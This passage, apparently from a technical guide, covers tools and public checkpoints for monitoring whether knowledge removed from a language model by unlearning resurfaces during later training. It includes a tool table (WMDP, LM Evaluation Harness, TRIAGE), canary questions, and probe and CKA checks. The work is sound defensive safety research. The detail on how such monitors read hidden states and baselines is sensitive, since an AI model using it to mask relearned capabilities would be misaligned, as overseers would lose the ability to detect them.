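| WMDP | A model | Multiple-choice scores | Zephyr and many others | Last listed question changes in April 2024 |
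| LM Evaluation Harness | A model and a test file | Test scores | Most common model formats | New version in May 2026 |
| TRIAGE code | The original and current models, and three sets of text | Sensitivity shifts and a class | Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Zephyr-7B, Qwen3-32B | Link in the paper, upkeep unclear |
| Score-prediction code | A checkpoint and questions with known success rates | Predicted success rates | OLMo 3 7B and 32B, Apertus 8B | Link in the paper, upkeep unclear |

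None of these tools runs the whole process. OpenUnlearning comes closest, but its standard commands evaluate one model on a fixed benchmark. A developer still has to write the program that picks up each new checkpoint, runs the checks, compares the results with the baselines and raises an alarm. The developer also has to provide the private canary questions, the control sets and the secure handling of retrained copies. A developer can start by adding the canary questions to the LM Evaluation Harness as a custom test, saving the hidden states in the same run, and borrowing the stress tests from OpenUnlearning.

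### Public checkpoints for practice

Developers can test a monitor on public models before using it on their own. OLMo 3 and Apertus are useful for this because their developers have published checkpoints from throughout training. Liu and colleagues used OLMo 3 7B checkpoints from step 200,000 to the end of pretraining, and others from instruction tuning and reasoning training. Ai2, which develops OLMo, also publishes the training code and data, so a developer can search the data for documents on a chosen subject.

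A developer could run the checks on these checkpoints to see how much probe readings, CKA and feature strengths vary when nothing has been removed. They could then remove a harmless subject from one checkpoint, continue training on the published data, and see which check first detects its return. Many of the 450 or more models released with OpenUnlearning have known histories, so they are good for checking whether a measure can tell a model that has the knowledge from one that never had it. But they are mostly small models trained on text about invented authors, and they don't form a continuous training run in which a removed capability could gradually return.
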